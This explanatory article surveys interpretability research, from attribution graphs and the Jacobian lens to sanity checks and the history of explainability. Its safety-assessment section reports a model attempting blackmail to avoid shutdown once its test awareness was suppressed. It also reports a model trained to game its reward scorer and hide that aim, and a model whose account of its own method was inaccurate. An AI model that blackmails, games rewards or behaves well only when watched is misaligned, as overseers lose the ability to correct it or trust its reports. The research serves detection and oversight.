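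The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read the network. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. But even 15 per cent of 331 million is about 50 million weights, compared with 2.9 million in the original network. When the researchers cut the weights to roughly the original number, the network performed much worse.

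In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, so a better filter probably wouldn't help much. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of features, and that the same network might look much simpler if described in terms such as languages or parts of speech, though nobody has found such a description yet.

This study doesn't refute Cammarata, because the researchers did not test whether neurons have one main job, and their model was tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped. But the interference between "IN" and "utions" occurs on a path with no neurons, so it would remain even if every neuron had only one job. Cammarata may be right that superposition is a bad explanation of the mixtures in single neurons, while overlapping directions still make the connections hard to read.

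### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

Critics of Cammarata's essay disagreed with him mostly about how much follows from readable neurons. *Media Monitor* reports three reactions from MIT Technology Review's article. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works, and complained that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field.

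Potts's description was reasonable in October, when the essay was explicitly a working hypothesis. It fits less well after the November studies, which tested parts of the hypothesis by removing and moving neurons. His second point is still valid, because those studies explain little about how a model plans an answer or decides to deceive someone.

Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90 per cent have different denominators, so they don't directly contradict each other. Cammarata counted poles that an observer could label. Hilton estimated how much of a model's workings researchers understand, which has no agreed unit. At Hilton's own organisation, the largest trained network that researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. 0.01 per cent would be a generous estimate for a frontier model by that standard.

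The modular addition network shows that correct labels for neurons can fail to explain how a network works. One could have correctly labelled about 85 per cent of its neurons "frequency 14", "frequency 35" and so on. But neurons in the pizza networks also follow single frequencies, so these labels don't show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza method. To learn how the network added, researchers had to work out how its neurons combined.

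Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and how it processes a sentence depends on how they act together. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question. It is also uncertain how far his results extend beyond open-weight models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot check the methods on laboratories' closed architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

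One way to narrow the gap between the two percentages would be to replace thousands of neurons at once with simulations based only on their descriptions, and see whether the model still works. Tigges and colleagues' 73 per cent applies to single neurons, and errors that do little harm individually could do much more when combined.

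## Tracing single answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers replaced all of a language model's neurons at once, using learned features rather than simulations based on descriptions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The researchers aimed to explain single answers by finding the internal steps that led from one prompt to the next word.

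### From neurons to a graph

The learned features come from a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues let each feature contribute to its own layer and to every later one, which makes the resulting circuits shorter:

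a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ)·a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training brings ŷ_ℓ close to the neurons' real output while keeping most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

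A model that runs on these features alone works only moderately well, because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested such a replacement for an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the features miss part of the neurons' real output. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the explanation.

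The benefit of fixing so much is that the features now affect one another in a simple way. Before the threshold, a feature's input is just a sum,

h_t = Σ a_s·w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of an earlier feature and w_(s→t) is the strength of its connection to feature t. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for state capitals, 1 from features for Dallas and −0.5 from error terms. Its input is 5.5, and Texas supplied a little over half of it. An attribution graph records every such contribution, with the features as nodes and the contributions as the lines between them.

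Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. To prune the graph, the researchers rescale the contributions to each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence along paths of every length is then

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Keeping only the nodes and lines that most influence the answer removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain. Researchers label these by looking at texts that activate each feature, then group similar ones by hand.

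All of this describes the replacement model, which might work differently from Claude. So the last step is to suppress or add a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before measuring the results.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin.

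The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

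The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing test, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that the circuit is partly specialised for states.

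The experiment outlines a mechanism by showing that the model uses an intermediate step, but it doesn't show how the model's weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph had two main parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other determined the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

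When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, not the steps the model described. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right and nobody has trained the model to deceive.

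Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by interfering with one at a time. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 and 6. The explanation correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

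The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model evidently uses the same mechanism in more than one prompt, although the researchers don't know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

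### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and they say that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, but checking it can take longer. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take roughly half a year to a year of full-time work and might give 250 satisfying explanations.

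The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, so a substantial part of what the neurons do is left in error terms that nobody can interpret. The gaps are larger on unusual text. In one case, the model refused a user's request for password-stealing software that was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

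A more basic problem is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so it can follow information from one token to another but cannot explain why the model moved it. In one test, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it left out the most important step, how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless".

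Researchers can also mislabel features. Based on ordinary text, they first labeled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They caught the mistake because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such check exists for features about refusal or deception. Features also don't always match the concepts people care about. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

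The replacement can also find shortcuts that the original doesn't take. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* shows this in a small logical model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps, which the usual penalty on active features encouraged. Its behaviour still matched the original's, so only tests on the original's internals could reveal the difference. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the replacement predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, but much less well many layers later.

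### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's next major tool needs far less human work but answers a narrower question. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words. They first measure how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, then average over a thousand texts:

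J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′)/∂h_(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, they compute

softmax(W_U·norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the model's own table for turning final activations into scores for each possible token. The words at the top are those that such an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because it separates what an activation generally leads to from its use in one particular sentence.

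Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". They repeated this on 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

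Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". They compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

They call the set of representations visible through the lens a "workspace", after a theory in neuroscience in which many brain processes read from a shared store. They take no position on whether models have experiences. To test the shared store, they exchanged the representation of France for that of China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Of 192 such exchanges, with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when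 they doubled the strength. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, cautions that it is only a hope that the space defined by the lens approximates the one in which the model reasons.

Much of the model's processing also happens outside this space. In one experiment, researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The visible representations accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

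A lens reading therefore detects a state, such as the presence of "spider" at a certain layer. The exchanges reveal part of the mechanism by showing that the model uses this state. They don't explain how the model got from webs to spiders or from spiders to eight, and Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a representation to enter the workspace.

Some readings also make no sense, and the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate average for each, and combines the averages using learned weights that mostly discard clusters giving poor readings. It also traces effects back through the network with less noise and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary results, published in October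 2026, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. It still only detects states and doesn't explain how they arise.

A different tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into sentences and is trained to produce sentences from which the activations can be reconstructed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark, these sentences indicated that a model had registered that it was being evaluated. The sentences can contain false claims, so an auditor has to confirm them another way.

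### Internal readings in safety assessments

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. In a scenario from Anthropic's audits of its models, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and finds out that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional".

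In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and other words that indicate an artificial situation. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. Using the internal readings, the researchers found what the ordinary test had missed, that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

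Published assessments of new models now also include internal readings, as in the alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the card, lists sparse autoencoder features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among those the researchers examined. Such a feature detects a state and can direct an auditor to a suspicious passage, but it doesn't explain how the model chose its action.

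The best check on a detector is a model with a known problem. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers knew the aim, so they knew which words to count. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice these words among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

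### From a few traced answers to an open box

Researchers can therefore find out something about how a large language model reaches an answer, but these results fall far short of showing that the black box is open. Anthropic's post on the 2025 papers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

One obstacle is that the Dallas graph covers only one sentence, and the route it describes coexists with others. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the modular addition network, by contrast, applied to every possible input and to nearly everything useful in the network. Nobody can combine graphs like the Dallas one into an account of the whole model, partly because the features differ from prompt to prompt.

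The other obstacle is that finding nothing proves little. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous hidden mechanism, and tracing would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If tracing finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent. A method that caught 95 per cent of such mechanisms would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent, but nobody knows the detection rate for a model like Claude. The lens could also miss dangerous mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the workspace, much as the model wrote Spanish without using the representation they had changed.

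Researchers in the field often reply that biology advances in the same way. In an essay for Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also arose without anyone designing them. Biologists have no complete account of a single human cell, but they have tested many partial explanations well enough to develop drugs that work.

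This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the Dallas result as incomplete. Researchers have learned something about the model if their explanation correctly predicts "Sacramento", whatever else remains unknown. But knowing how a drug works doesn't show that it is safe. The drug can still cause harm through another mechanism, which is why regulators require trials on many patients.

Biologists can also usually expect a mechanism found in one person to exist in others. Lindsey and colleagues say it is an open question how far their findings apply to other models, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku with newer models. On the other hand, researchers can run the same model twice with a single feature changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. If mechanisms carry over between models, partial explanations could accumulate much faster than they did in biology.

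## Small networks with several equally good explanations

Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku ruled out one rival explanation of its answer, but nobody can list every other explanation that predicts the same result. Researchers can list them all for a network with only a handful of neurons, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) does so for networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

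A network built by hand shows how such a search works. It has four neurons that read the inputs a and b,

p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a),

and it answers 1 if p − 2q + r + s is above 0.5. For the inputs 1 and 0 the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the answer is 1. For 1 and 1 it is 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the answer is 0.

To test whether a subset of the four neurons is enough to compute XOR, we set the others to zero and try all four inputs. Six of the 16 subsets pass, and the smallest are p with q and r with s. These two circuits use different algorithms. Neurons p and q detect whether at least one input is 1 and cancel the result if both are. Neurons r and s detect when only a is 1 and when only b is 1, and together they compute |a − b|.

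Méloux and colleagues ran this kind of search on trained networks. In one small XOR network, they found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found, on average, more than 500 labellings per circuit that were consistent with the activations. There are so many partly because an activation is a number, so the reader has to decide which values count as "true". In the hand-built network, p can be 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does.

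The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which replaces some of the network's activations on one input with their values from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms passed every such test on the same network, and a single algorithm could pass with more than one set of neurons.

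Larger networks had more explanations, as one would expect if they have more neurons to spare. Networks trained on several functions at once still had more than one explanation, though training on more functions should reduce the number, because a circuit must then pass the tests for each function.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. The two pairs in the hand-built network are equally small, and Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both accurate and minimal. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that, under a widely used set of formal criteria, a "faithful, complete and minimal" circuit can contain a smaller one that also meets all three.

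This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to change a network. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the hand-built network from computing XOR. Tests show that p and q are enough to compute it, so the engineer removes them, but the network still answers correctly using r and s. Researchers have seen something similar in language models, where other components make up for the loss when an important one is removed. They call this the "hydra effect".

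### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to depend on the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will give about 50 false alarms.

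*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in networks with random weights. In one experiment, linear probes were trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same kind of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

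A probe can classify sentiment well from a random network's activations because the network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. Sentences containing "awful" still produce different activations from sentences containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference. The probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that BERT learned to work out sentiment.

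The comparison with random copies amounts to a simple statistical test. If B copies are tried and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Some findings survive this test. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The model's word embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. The figure fell to about 38 per cent after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that. The model seems to learn some geography in its layers, but much of what the probes detect was already in the embeddings.

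Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to identify the words that activated each feature. For the larger models, its scores on this task were similar for the random copies and the trained networks.

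The features from random networks mostly responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "small", while those from the later layers of trained networks were more abstract. The score didn't reflect this difference because a feature that detects one word is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. They also note that when Bricken and colleagues made this comparison on a one-layer model, the scores did distinguish the trained network from a random one.

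Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On editing what the model knows, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In one version, every direction in the dictionary had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, though training could still contribute up to 36 per cent of the direction's squared length. Even so, a fully learned dictionary should have done much better if these scores measured how well a dictionary matches the model's own features.

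They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Each type reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type found 99.9 per cent, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the true directions in real activations are unknown, and it would have been impossible to tell from the reconstruction error alone which autoencoder had found the most.

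### How hard it is to find a circuit

Each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets to check, so an exhaustive search is possible only in tiny networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a more efficient search could avoid this growth. They studied ordinary layered networks and defined a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that produces the same output as the full network when all the other neurons are set to zero.

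Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size, such as 50 neurons, for one particular input is NP-complete, like verifying a ReLU network. If the circuit has to work for every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. A proposed circuit is easy to check on one input by running it, but checking it for all inputs can require an enormous search. This may be one reason circuits that look right on a test set often fail elsewhere. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automating the search for circuits with provable guarantees.

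Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and approximate answers don't help much. Unless a standard conjecture is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size chosen by the user. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so an efficient way to repeat Méloux and colleagues' count on a large network is unlikely.

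Other questions are easy to answer. Running the network on two sets of pictures is enough to find the neurons that respond to every picture in one set and to none in the other. Another easy task is finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run per neuron.

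The result depends on the order of removal. Suppose we test the hand-built XOR network on all four inputs after each removal. The order p, q, r gives the circuit of r and s, while the order s, r, q gives the circuit of p and q. If we remove q first, the network fails immediately, and the method returns all four neurons, including some that aren't needed. A popular automatic method for finding circuits also removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that changes the network's behaviour little. Adolfi and colleagues think this automatic method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones, which would help explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

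These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier, as the aircraft networks were for verifiers. Researchers can also translate the single-input problems into logic puzzles, for which fast practical solvers exist. Redundancy might help too, since a search is more likely to find a working circuit if there are many, but it also makes it harder to tell which circuit explains the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure of this kind but think the experimental evidence so far suggests they don't. If someone plants a behaviour in a network, cryptographic theory shows that in some cases nobody can find it efficiently, even with access to all the weights.

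### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that many of the competing explanations differ only in ways that don't matter. Someone who only wants to know what the hand-built network computes can say "XOR" and ignore the difference between the two pairs. This is reasonable as long as the differences don't affect the question being asked. The clock and pizza algorithms also compute the same sums, but the pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks, so anyone who wants to predict a network's mistakes needs to know which one it uses.

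Another reply is that stricter causal tests leave fewer explanations. Setting neurons to zero is a crude test, and interchange interventions can do better. If the hand-built network gets the inputs 0 and 0 but p is set to 1, its value for the inputs 0 and 1, the sum becomes 1 and the answer changes from 0 to 1. The explanation that uses only r and s predicts no change, so it is wrong. Setting r to 1 in the same way refutes the explanation that uses only p and q. Similar tests on every neuron rule out five of the six circuits, leaving only the complete network, which computes XOR in two ways and adds the results.

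*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same thing for an even simpler network, in which two neurons copy the input and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. It also proves that if some explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. Which tests to add is obvious in these small examples, but in a large network, a backup route may be active only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose it is an open problem.

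Geiger and colleagues give a general definition of when an algorithm explains a network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, but it depends on how one matches variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated.

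The reason is roughly that the activations usually still contain enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can recover it and then calculate whatever the algorithm needs, so the translation performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations. This restriction is sensible if networks store features as directions, but the causal test itself cannot justify that assumption. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed the test in the same small network.

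Méloux and colleagues also consider the more practical standard of judging an explanation by what it lets people predict or change. A single true explanation may then be unnecessary. The account based on p and q predicts the hand-built network's answers well enough but would mislead an engineer who wanted to disable the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is favorable to this view but notes that a practical test also needs a comparison. If changing randomly chosen neurons repairs a fault just as well as changing the ones in the explanation, the repair is no evidence that the explanation is right.

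## How interpretability researchers have described the problem, from the 1990s to 2026

Researchers can see every weight in a neural network, but since the 1990s they have changed their minds several times about what else they need to understand it. At first they thought they needed rules. The neural network's main rival at the time was the expert system, a program that applied rules supplied by human specialists. When an expert system recommended a drug, a doctor could ask which rules had led to the recommendation. A network trained on patient data might be more accurate, but the doctor could not find such rules by reading its weights.

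Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) surveyed the attempts to fill this gap in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. They argued that networks would not reach their full potential without some ability to explain their answers. Some of the methods they described take the network apart neuron by neuron. Suppose a neuron switches on when

3a + 2b + 2c > 4,

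where a, b and c are 1 if a patient has a fever, a cough or a recent journey abroad, and 0 otherwise. Trying all eight combinations gives the rule "fever, and either a cough or a journey". With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so practical methods took shortcuts. Other methods ignored the neurons and learned rules from the network's answers alone. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan, for example, grew a decision tree and asked the network for extra answers wherever a branch had too few examples.

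A set of rules has to agree with the network (the survey called this fidelity) and be short enough to read, and these aims conflict. Golea proved in 1996 that finding the shortest exact set of rules is intractable in the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues later proved a similar result for circuits. A more practical difficulty is that people can understand a rule only if its inputs mean something to them, as "fever" does to a doctor and the brightness of pixel 40,211 does not. When networks began to succeed on photographs, exact rules would have been as hard to read as the weights.

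### Reasons for single decisions

In the 2010s many researchers settled for less. They wanted to know why a network had made one particular decision, and they were willing to work this out afterwards without describing the whole network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's LIME (2016) makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph, and records the network's answer to each. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to the network f by minimising

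Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²,

where z runs over the altered copies and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. Only a few patches may count in g, and the user sees which ones. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who saw its answers, 10 trusted it. After they saw the explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did.

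SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. Suppose a network estimates a borrower's chance of default at 20 per cent with no information, 30 per cent given the borrower's income, 40 per cent given the debts and 70 per cent given both. Income adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20 points. The value for debts is 30 points, and the two values add up to the total rise of 50.

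LIME and SHAP don't require access to the weights, which made them popular with people who could only query a model. Relying only on queries also made them easy to manipulate. Both methods query the model with altered copies of an input, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) noticed that these copies often look unlike real data. They built a classifier that made racially biased decisions about real people but switched to a harmless rule for the artificial inputs. The explanations from LIME and SHAP then mostly showed the harmless rule.

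In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton observed that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that they wanted different things from interpretability, such as trust, fairness or evidence about causes. If a model is interpretable when a person can work through its whole calculation, a small enough neural network is interpretable but a weighted sum of thousands of inputs is not. Lipton also warned that a plausible explanation given after a decision can be false. He noted that people who discriminated in hiring and college admissions had attributed their choices to virtues such as leadership and originality.

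Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to test some of these accounts in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map colours each pixel according to its influence on the network's answer. The simplest version uses the derivative

∂S/∂xᵢ,

where S is the score for the chosen label and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. An honest map should fall apart, because the network no longer recognises anything. Maps from the plain derivative did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. They still outlined the bird or the dog. So does an ordinary edge detector, which has learned nothing. The maps had looked convincing because people expected an explanation of "bird" to be shaped like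 a bird.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that better tests would not be enough, because a separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the model on every input, nobody would need the original model. If it agrees on 90 per cent of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a defendant or patient can't tell which group they are in.

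Rudin's alternative was to start with a model that people can read. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that can draw on more than 130 facts about a defendant, to predict who will be arrested again. Rudin and her collaborators found a list of three rules that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She also argued more generally that when many different models are almost equally accurate on the same data, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

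This argument is strong for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, and a lender or a court would need a good reason to ignore it. It is weaker for photographs and text. Rudin pointed to image networks that explain a label by matching parts of a picture to parts of training pictures, but an ordinary deep network still determines whether the parts match. For text, nobody has a list of rules that can write a decent letter, so anyone who wants a chatbot has to accept an unreadable model.

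Her point about fidelity also proves less than it seems to, because an explanation that omits much of a model can still be right about what it includes. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers still had to examine the model's internal workings to find out which parts of an explanation were right.

### The network as a program

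By 2020 a group around Chris Olah was treating trained networks somewhat like compiled programs whose source code had been lost. Elhage and colleagues (2021) made the comparison explicit in a passage that testingthewaters quotes. They hoped to make a transformer's computations readable, as a programmer might with "complicated binaries". They also hoped to anticipate safety problems in models not yet built, which explaining a single past decision could not do.

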